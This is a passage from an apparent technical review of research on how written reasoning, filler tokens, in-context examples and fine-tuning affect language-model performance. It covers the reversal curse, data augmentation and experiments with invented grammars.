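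Wei and colleagues found earlier that prompting models to write only an equation before answering barely helped on GSM8K. They concluded that the problems were too hard to translate into an equation without reasoning in words. Sprague and colleagues' tests point to a further possible reason, since a model with the right equation may still fail to solve it in one go.

Even so, planning was a serious weakness in 2022. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to wrong answers on GSM8K. They judged 46% of them almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic or a missing step, and found major errors of understanding or coherence in the other 54%. An interpreter can fix slips in arithmetic but not errors of understanding.

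### Whether the content of the steps matters

If written steps helped only by giving a model more passes through its network, meaningless text of the same length would help just as much. If the content of the steps mattered, errors in them should make the answers worse.

Small differences in the wording of worked examples matter little. Three members of Wei's team each wrote their own reasoning for the same examples, and one also wrote a terser version. LaMDA did much better with any of these than with bare answers. Minor errors in the examples may not matter much either. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, which found that longer reasoning raised accuracy even when it contained minor mistakes, and that very concise reasoning lowered it. A model may still need sound reasoning of its own. Wei's team read 50 of LaMDA's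 correct answers and found that the reasoning was correct throughout in 48 of them.

A harsher test replaces the reasoning with filler. Wei and colleagues' rows of dots did not help, and neither did filler in the commercial models that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026). That paper found gains in newer models. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer, after five examples in the same format. Without training to use the filler, the open model DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

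The filler did nothing when it came before the question, because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read. Numbers or letters helped less in scrambled order than in sequence.

Brauer and colleagues then looked at the network's internal activations while it processed the filler, and could often read off the numbers it was using. For sums of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the row of dots, the second later, and the total just before the answer. To test whether the model used these values, they copied the activations over the dots from one question into the run for another question with a different fact. With 100 dots, the model switched to the first question's answer 13% of the time.

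The same analysis found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value formed just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers as in direct answering, but across more positions. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room to compute in its usual single pass, without letting it write down a result and build on it. This fits the large drops in performance that He and colleagues saw on mathematics problems when they replaced reasoning models' chains of thought with filler.

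The benefit of filler also varies between models and tasks. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding spaces, dots and similar characters raised scores on multiple-choice exams by up to 12.4 points, and that larger models gained less. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication and found that the kinds of filler that lowered its scores most with no examples in the prompt gave the best scores with five or ten examples. On multi-step arithmetic, the model scored near zero with or without filler.

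### Remembering a fact

Written steps seem unable to help with simple factual questions, such as where a band played its first concert, because the model has either learned the fact or not. Consistent with this, Sprague and colleagues found a modest gain on knowledge questions, much of it from calculations.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B hard factual questions without a search engine. All three did better with reasoning on, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled. Questions that required several steps gained no more than simple ones, so breaking a question into parts wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

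Part of the gain came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, this raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come simply from turning reasoning on. Repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and no length matched real reasoning.

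Most of the remaining gain came from the content of the reasoning. The model's reasoning on these questions rarely contained logical steps, but it did mention related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Recalling a musician's band and its home city, for example, may help a model recall where the musician was born. But the model can also invent related facts, and chains that contained invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

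Reasoning helps models recall facts mostly by drawing out what they have already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that it recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model has stored but fails to produce directly, and only 5% to 15% of the facts it hasn't stored. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reverse the usual direction of a fact and 12 on direct ones.

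These findings are compatible with the small gains Sprague and colleagues reported in 2024. Most of their knowledge questions were multiple choice, where recognising the answer is enough, and their models hadn't been trained to reason at length.

### Asking for reasoning the model already does

A prompt to think step by step helps less if the model already reasons without it. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompt still helps. They gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, asking each one 25 times per prompt. In one prompt they told the model to answer directly, in another they told it to think step by step, and in a third they left the choice to the model.

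Models without built-in reasoning generally scored higher when prompted to think step by step than when told to answer directly. The average score rose by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by a statistically insignificant 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Many of these models wrote some reasoning anyway when the prompt didn't specify how to answer, so part of the gain comes from removing the instruction to answer directly, which few users would give.

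Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain conflicts with the results of Sprague and colleagues, who found no gain for the same model on GPQA, the larger collection these questions come from. But all 14 models they tested scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with either kind of prompt. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so those scores provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, which revealed errors that a single trial can miss. When they counted only the questions that a model got right every time, the step-by-step prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2%. Small inconsistencies lower this score sharply, since a model with a 99% chance of being right each time has only a 78% chance of being right all 25 times. Written reasoning can help with hard questions while adding occasional errors on easy ones.

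Three of the eight models were reasoning models, and the prompt made little difference to their scores. The average score rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20% to 80% longer. These figures measure the effect of the instruction, not of reasoning itself, since a reasoning model can still think before replying when asked for a direct answer.

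### Worked examples for reasoning models

DeepSeek's researchers warned in their report on R1 that worked examples might make a reasoning model worse. Ge and colleagues tested this on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, and concluded the opposite. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of the problems with no examples, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 6.7% with no examples to 36.7% with one.

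The low starting points are the main reason for doubt. A score of 10% is very low for a reasoning model of this size. Results from He and colleagues imply that Qwen3-32B, a similar-sized model, solves more than 80% of the same problems when it can use its chain of thought. Ge and colleagues' prompt without examples contained only the question followed by the word "Answer", which may have been very different from the format in which the models learned to reason. On another mathematics test, many replies to this prompt contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning.

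Other replies went wrong in the opposite way. On the AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model produced an average of 414 phrases such as "Wait" per problem. Ge and colleagues call this overthinking, but it looks more like a model stuck in a loop. Their models always chose the most probable next token, which can encourage repetition. With five examples, the count fell to 2.6 and accuracy rose to 43.3%. The examples may simply have got the model to start and finish a normal solution, without teaching it much about mathematics.

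DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, built on Meta's Llama and tested with a slightly different prompt, had a much higher baseline, solving 36.7% of the AIME problems without help. Five examples lowered this to 23.3%, and "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 3.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop with five examples was four problems. The model also did worse with examples on GSM8K and another competition, but better on two other tests. Ge and colleagues left it out when they compared different numbers of examples, so their finding that a single example works best comes only from models with weak baselines.

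Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) found in *Absurd World* that examples lowered the accuracy of a full-sized reasoning model. They described penalty shootouts with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked models who had won. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, answered every question correctly without examples. With three solved examples, it scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. The average across all 14 models fell from 94.6% to 81.8%.

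The comparison is flawed because Albright and colleagues tested prompts with examples only on questions from the harder half of the original set. The harder questions could account for some of the fall in weaker models, but they don't explain R1's fall well, because R1 had made no mistakes on either half. The more likely causes are the examples themselves or the change of format they brought, but Albright and colleagues don't separate the two.

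On this evidence, examples can make up for a bad prompt to a reasoning model, but there is little sign that they improve a model that is already working well.

### Lost marks for format

Asking for reasoning can also lower a score without making the model worse at the problem. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models written descriptions of rooms and asked questions of increasing difficulty. The hardest task was to produce a map of the objects in JSON, a data format that a program can read only if every bracket and comma is in place.

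The reasoning prompt reduced the share of valid JSON in 11 of the 13 models. The worst case was Mistral-7B, which fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the model using up its limited space on reasoning before it got to the map. A longer limit, or a separate request for the map after the reasoning, might prevent much of the drop.

The same prompt helped some models on questions about how a room looks from another viewpoint. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 10.2% to 42.7%. Qwen3.5-Flash gained 24 points on these questions and lost 20 on the maps, so an average over both would hide both effects. Format doesn't explain every loss, since Qwen2.5-7B did 16 points worse on the viewpoint questions, which don't require a map.

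### Reasoning on and off in recent models

Models with a reasoning switch allow a cleaner comparison than prompts do. Their results are close to the 2024 pattern, apart from the gains in factual recall. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. The benchmark also includes 72 subject areas where extra reasoning helps little or not at all, including general knowledge and simple factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues probably saw larger gains because they chose much harder facts.

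Step-by-step reasoning still clearly helps on tasks that require a model to keep track of changes. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compared "Think" and "Instruct" versions of models on five tests of state tracking and recall, and the Think versions consistently scored higher, often by large margins. But the versions were trained separately and have different weights, so the margins include the effects of both the training and the written reasoning.

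*SyntaxBench* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two 2026 models, using tasks that involve the individual letters of a string. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks where it was already close to perfect. Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on. The pattern was the same for English words and random letters, so familiarity with the words wasn't the cause. *SyntaxBench* attributes the losses to reasoning introducing variation in format, which does more harm than good when the model can already do the task without reasoning.

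## Invented facts in the prompt or in the training data

Pre-training data is usually too large for anyone to tell which sentences a model learned a fact from. Researchers who compare prompting with fine-tuning as ways of adding knowledge therefore invent facts that no model can have seen. They put the same facts in the prompt in one test and in the fine-tuning data in another, then ask questions whose answers can be inferred from the facts but aren't stated in them.

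### The reversal curse

The simplest question about an invented fact asks for it in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models fine-tuned on the statement that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, though a person who had read the statement could.

They used GPT-4 to invent 90 celebrities with a description of each. The training sentences always gave the name first for 30 of them and the description first for another 30. For the last 30, both orders appeared in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated in either order. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, this made 3,600 short documents. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the right answer after fine-tuning on these documents.

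| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to match a whole description exactly, which is harder than matching a name. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data, so the models hadn't learned the reversed fact even weakly. Smaller models failed in the same way, and so did one trained on 40,000 documents.

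When the sentence was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time. This was a much easier test because the prompt contained three solved examples and only one relevant sentence, so the model just had to copy the right phrase.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. When they gave it those parents and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training had the same weakness.

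### Why the fact goes in one way round

Next-token training on a sentence in which A comes before B lowers the loss

−log p(A) − log p(B | A).

The second term makes B more likely after A. Answering the reverse question depends on the probability of A after B, which the loss doesn't contain. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason. In a prompt, both names appear as text, and the model can use attention to find either one from the other.

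*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer with simplified inputs. The model's weights amount to a table of scores linking each name in a question to each possible answer. Training on wife-to-husband sentences raises each wife's score for her own husband, but in the husband-to-wife part of the table, every wife ends up with the same score. The model is therefore no more likely to name the right wife than any other, just as GPT-3 was no more likely to name the right celebrity.

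### One nonsense fact and its tests

Berglund and colleagues focused on fine-tuning and tried prompts only briefly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used four datasets and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Material | What the model has to work out |
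|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | the 3,600 descriptions | who fits a description, when training gave the name first |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 documents | whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | how troff and yomp are related |
| Hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | rephrasings, reversals, syllogisms and facts about barely described categories |

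The hierarchy copies real relations among animals and objects but replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. Dogs become gruds, mammals become abmes, and warm-blooded becomes rony. The structure stays natural, but what a model already knows about dogs doesn't help it.

Suppose one article says that gruds are a type of abmes. The rephrasing test changes the wording but keeps gruds first, and mainly checks that the model has learned the material. In the reversal test, the correct answer is "abmes include gruds". For the syllogism, another article says that abmes are rony, and the model has to conclude that gruds are rony. A wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where the articles apply "zept" to another category, so the model can't pick the answer just by recognising a familiar phrase. In the hardest test, the articles give only one fact about gruds, that they are abmes,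 and the model has to infer the rest from what is true of abmes.

For in-context learning, Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in the prompt and told the model to use them. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps and left them out of the prompt. In both cases they computed the probability the model gave each possible answer and counted it as right if the correct answer had the highest probability.

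### Large differences and small ones

On the celebrity reversals, the model scored near 100% with the descriptions in its prompt and near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. Part of the gap comes from this bias, which fine-tuning introduced. But even without it, a model that hadn't learned the reversed facts would score only about 25%.

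The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons, probably because the model had difficulty with the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context accuracy fell considerably too. On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because some conclusions resemble their premises. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may give "All X include Z" a high probability through word association alone. Most syllogisms don't allow this shortcut, and in-context learning did much better overall.

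In-context learning did moderately better than fine-tuning on the hierarchy, mainly on reversals and syllogisms. Neither method did well on categories with only one known fact, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped.

Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy, so the reversal curse has exceptions. When facts are connected, other sentences can point to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may link eagles to birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

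*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with small transformers trained from scratch on a similar hierarchy. The models handled reversals fairly well when the data contained strong associations. Their scores fell when the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, which made association less useful. Much of the success on connected facts therefore probably comes from association rather than from recalling the sentence in reverse.

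Lampinen and colleagues scored the model on whether it ranked the right answer first among a few options, but a model that can do this might not produce the answer unaided. In the largest in-context tests, they also included only one in eight documents, because the model did worse with longer prompts. The documents repeated many facts, but the prompt may still have left some out, which would make in-context learning look worse than it is.

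They ran the main experiments on a single model, and the result depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the hierarchy's syllogisms. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found more generally that open-weight models often have trouble using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when the models' internal activations encode those meanings.

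A model also has to learn how to reverse a fact stated in the prompt. In *Latent learning*, small transformers learned thousands of invented relations, most of them in both directions. They could recall facts in the trained direction and reverse a fact in the prompt, but scored near zero when they had to reverse one from memory. Adding the relevant training document to the prompt solved this, but only if the training data included some documents that stated a relation both ways. Without those, accuracy was about 12% even with the document in the prompt.

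### Writing out the inferences before training

Lampinen and colleagues used the model's skill with prompts to improve its fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. The model gets one training sentence at a time and writes rephrasings and reversals of it. The instructions include a solved example, in which "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. The model gets the whole training set in its prompt, along with one document from the set, and writes out everything that follows from that document together with the others. This is how "gruds are rony" could enter the data, even if its two premises are in different articles.
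3. The researchers add these inferences to the original documents, usually split into single sentences, and fine-tune on the result.
4. At test time, the prompt contains only the question.

Fine-tuning on this larger dataset did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities and better on the comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. It even improved answers to rephrased questions, which required no inference.

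Splitting the documents matters because if one document states a fact and then its reversal, the model can predict the second sentence from the first. Little loss remains on the second sentence, so training on it barely changes the weights.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) uses 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled even with the item in the prompt.

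The most effective remedy was to have the model write questions about each item and answer them with the item in its prompt, then fine-tune it on the questions and answers alone. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to their in-context scores. When Park and colleagues left the item in front of the questions during training, the models learned almost nothing, because the answers were already easy to predict from the item and there was little error for training to correct.

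Self-distillation applies the same idea to probabilities instead of written sentences. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token of that response towards the teacher's. In the notation of the first section, this brings p(y | x; θ) closer to p(y | φ, x; θ), so the effect of the added text φ moves into the weights.

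Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The model learned the new facts better than with supervised fine-tuning and lost less of its earlier ability. Putting the articles in the prompt would avoid this loss altogether.

### Where the inference takes place

Augmented fine-tuning beats in-context learning partly because it includes in-context learning. The model reverses "gruds are a type of abmes" while the sentence is in its prompt, and training then stores "abmes include gruds" as another fact. At test time, the model recalls that fact in the order it learned it. This explanation doesn't require fine-tuning to have taught the model to reverse facts stored in its weights.

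If this account is right, augmenting some facts should do nothing for the rest. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on two invented hierarchies, each with 7,140 documents and 350 categories, but augmented only the first. The model had to write out all the correct answers, which removes the doubt about multiple-choice scoring. On the second hierarchy, augmenting the first gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

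The model can also make the inference when the question arrives, if it first recalls the relevant facts in a chain of thought. To train it to do this, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned it on a few sample chains of thought written by a separate model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers about the first hierarchy. For a fair comparison, they also used reinforcement learning on the models that answered without written reasoning.

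On syllogisms from the first hierarchy, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. It did similarly well on the second hierarchy, although it had seen that one only in the original documents. It had therefore learned a way of using stored facts that doesn't depend on someone preparing the inferences in advance.

Reversals remained hard when the model had no other way to reach the answer. The model can combine "gruds are abmes" with "abmes are rony" by recalling each sentence from its opening word, but it would need to recall a sentence from its end to identify a celebrity from a description.

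The model got around this by guessing names and checking them. Asked for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the people it remembered and recalled each one's description, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer, among others. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so it never had to recall a fact in reverse. The fine-tuned model that answered directly failed even with 16 attempts, so drawing more samples couldn't make up for the missing search.

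The method works only if the model produces the right name and then accurately recalls that person's description. Chaudhry and colleagues had to add training examples of giving a random name on request to get the model to produce the names at all. Even then, its accuracy on a single attempt was low, well below that of in-context learning. The search also covered only 120 names. A real model has learned about far more people, so it would need some other clue to narrow the search.

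### Training that stores both directions

A more direct remedy is to train the model to predict A from B as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal questions than models trained the standard way.

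Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what makes such methods work. In one of their formats, a copy of the sentence with some words hidden comes before the full sentence. When A is hidden, the model has to predict it after seeing B. This format raised the reversal accuracy of Gemma-3 4B from near zero to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. When they never hid A, accuracy was 0% on both.

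The model's internal activations for a fact and its reversal remained far apart, and a simple linear test couldn't distinguish a fact and its reversal from two unrelated facts. This suggests that successful training stores the reversed fact separately instead of creating one representation that works in both directions, although the test could have missed a more complex link between them.

Ma and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model can infer the reverse of a fact instead of having to memorise both directions. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages, using three kinds of statement: "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". None of these states that Bob's wife is Alice, and only the first identifies a couple. Yet accuracy on questions such as "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from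 near zero to about 50%.

The second statement requires the model to predict Alice, so the result is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that A must be something the model learns to predict. But it contradicts the assumption that training must show A following from B. In effect, the model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and applies to Bob what it learned about Alice's husband.

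The recipe is fragile, however. Replacing the second statement with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying whichever name came last in the question, which led to the answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only about 10% when they were three tokens long, and most real names and descriptions are longer than that.

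### Stored facts without a way to reach them

Fine-tuning can also make existing knowledge easier to use. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. The models learned the facts and could complete sentences like those in training, but they failed on prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", where only the earlier pairs show that the answer should be a country.

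Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on such lists for half of the subjects. Afterward the models could answer for the other half too, although fine-tuning had not repeated any facts about them. These facts were already in the weights from pre-training, and fine-tuning taught the models to infer from the examples which fact to retrieve.

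## Invented grammars learned from equal data

A prompt can state an invented fact in one sentence, but a model has to infer the pattern behind solved examples from several of them, because no single example states it. Researchers long disagreed about whether models infer such patterns better through few-shot prompting or fine-tuning, largely because they seldom tested both methods with the same model and the same examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave both methods equal data from invented grammars, which no model could have been trained on before.

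### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) reported an early result in favour of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 20 to 70 examples per task and compared it with GPT-3 prompted with the same number of examples. Across nine datasets, the fine-tuned T0 scored 72.4%, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters.

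However, the two models had very different starting points. T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on a mixture of other language tasks, and it scored 66.9% on the nine datasets with no examples. The new fine-tuning added only about 5.5 points.

Several studies with the opposite bias concluded that prompting copes better with unfamiliar questions. They compared very large prompted models with fine-tuned models of a few hundred million parameters. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this mismatch by using the same OPT models for both methods, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods got 16 examples, and the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs that share their words but may differ in meaning, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and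 "The lawyer thanked the judge".

On these pairs, fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 to 12 points in the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal. The mid-sized results make fine-tuning look somewhat better than it is, because most of the prompted models did little better than always giving the more common answer. OPT's 2,048-token context window also left no room for many more examples in the prompt, while fine-tuning could use any number.

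Longer context windows removed that limit. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts with hundreds of examples greatly improved results and sometimes matched specialised systems, although on some tasks more examples did not always help. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved steadily on nine of ten datasets each time the number of examples was multiplied.

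In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) put up to about 2,000 examples in the prompt for tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than the window could hold gave the best results on most datasets.

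Prompting's advantage here may come partly from how the fine-tuned model answered. It chose a category through a new output layer that initially had information about only the first token of each category's name, while the prompted model could use everything it had learned about the whole name.

Ghosh and colleagues name undertrained fine-tuning as another cause. They point out that Yin, He and colleagues, who favoured prompting in 2024, made only one pass over their training data, and that Awadalla and colleagues made two to five in 2022. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments, fine-tuning typically reached its best result after 7.5 passes for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3.

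### Valid strings and near misses

A grammar in this experiment is a set of rules for rewriting symbols until only digits remain. The table shows part of one grammar, with its symbols renamed.

| Symbol | Becomes one of these, with equal probability |
|---|---|
| A | B C D, or C D B |
| B | 3 1, or 1 2 3 |
| C | 9 8 7, or 8 7 |
| D | 6 5, or 6 4 5 |

Starting from A, one possible result is 3 1 8 7 6 5. Producing it takes four choices between two options, so its probability is 1 in 16. The full grammar adds more levels of rules above these. It allows about 34 billion strings of 30 to 72 digits, so a model can't succeed by memorising its examples.

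Ghosh and colleagues made invalid strings by editing valid ones. For example, replacing the 6 in 3 1 8 7 6 5 with a 4 gives 3 1 8 7 4 5, which breaks the rule for D. Some edits produce another valid string, such as inserting a 9 before the 8 to give 3 1 9 8 7 6 5, so the researchers checked every edited string with a parser and kept only the invalid ones.

A model that has learned the grammar should give valid strings a higher probability than invalid strings that are one edit away from a valid one. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Raw probabilities would be misleading because a prompt full of digit strings makes similar strings more likely, whether or not they are valid. Comparing valid and invalid strings under the same conditions largely cancels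 this effect.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning and prompting used the same 1 to 1,024 example strings, without any instructions. For fine-tuning, the team trained all the weights for up to 50 passes and took the best result. For prompting, they placed the examples before the test string, separated by marks such as semicolons. Repeating the examples up to 16 times made prompting worse.

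### Results on the trained grammar

Every model learned the grammar through fine-tuning, scoring above 0.99 once it had enough examples, such as 512. Results from in-context learning varied much more between model families.

| Models | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
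| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The fine-tuning column averages over training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, while the prompting column covers prompts with at most 32 strings, the most that every model could hold. Because of this difference, the table shows how much models differ within each method but does not measure the gap between methods. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting came close in only a few models, including Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

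A larger or newer model wasn't always better at learning from its prompt. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one, and Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B. As prompts grew longer, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving well before their 128,000-token limit and then got worse.

Ghosh and colleagues also wrote the same grammars in digits, in Latin letters and in tokens that rarely appear in pre-training data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, changing the tokens affected in-context learning more than changing the grammar did, and the rare tokens gave the worst results. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can adjust what the model learned about a token in pre-training, while prompting cannot. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that nonsense names lowered in-context accuracy on their invented celebrities.

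Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* that a one-layer transformer does no better than guessing from its prompt in the extreme case where the internal vectors for new inputs point in directions unrelated to those in training.

### Results on altered grammars

For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the lowest rules. The first change turned 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. The models learned only the original grammar, then had to tell valid strings of an altered grammar from near misses. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original.

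This is an unusual test of generalisation, because nothing in the examples reveals the new rule. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have good reason to reject 1 3 2. Fine-tuning taught the old rules better, but that didn't help with the new ones. The result doesn't show that the model missed something it could have learned with either method.

The result was different when Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison in ordinary language, using one of the datasets from Mosbach and colleagues. Fine-tuning did better on both the kinds of text used in training and other kinds. The task in that dataset stays the same when the text changes, so skill at the task can carry over.

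Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to keep its lead in models above 13 billion parameters, because size should help both methods. But with hundreds of examples, the smaller models already score above 0.99 after fine-tuning, so if larger models do better when prompted, the gap could only narrow. The study tested only models without instruction training and did not ask them for written reasoning.

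### Examples as clues to a known task

The differences between models depend partly on what a model does with examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that it recognises a task it already knows. Pre-training documents tend to stick to one "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and predicting the next word requires working out which concept applies. A prompt with examples sets the same problem. Writing c for a concept, the model's prediction is

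p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

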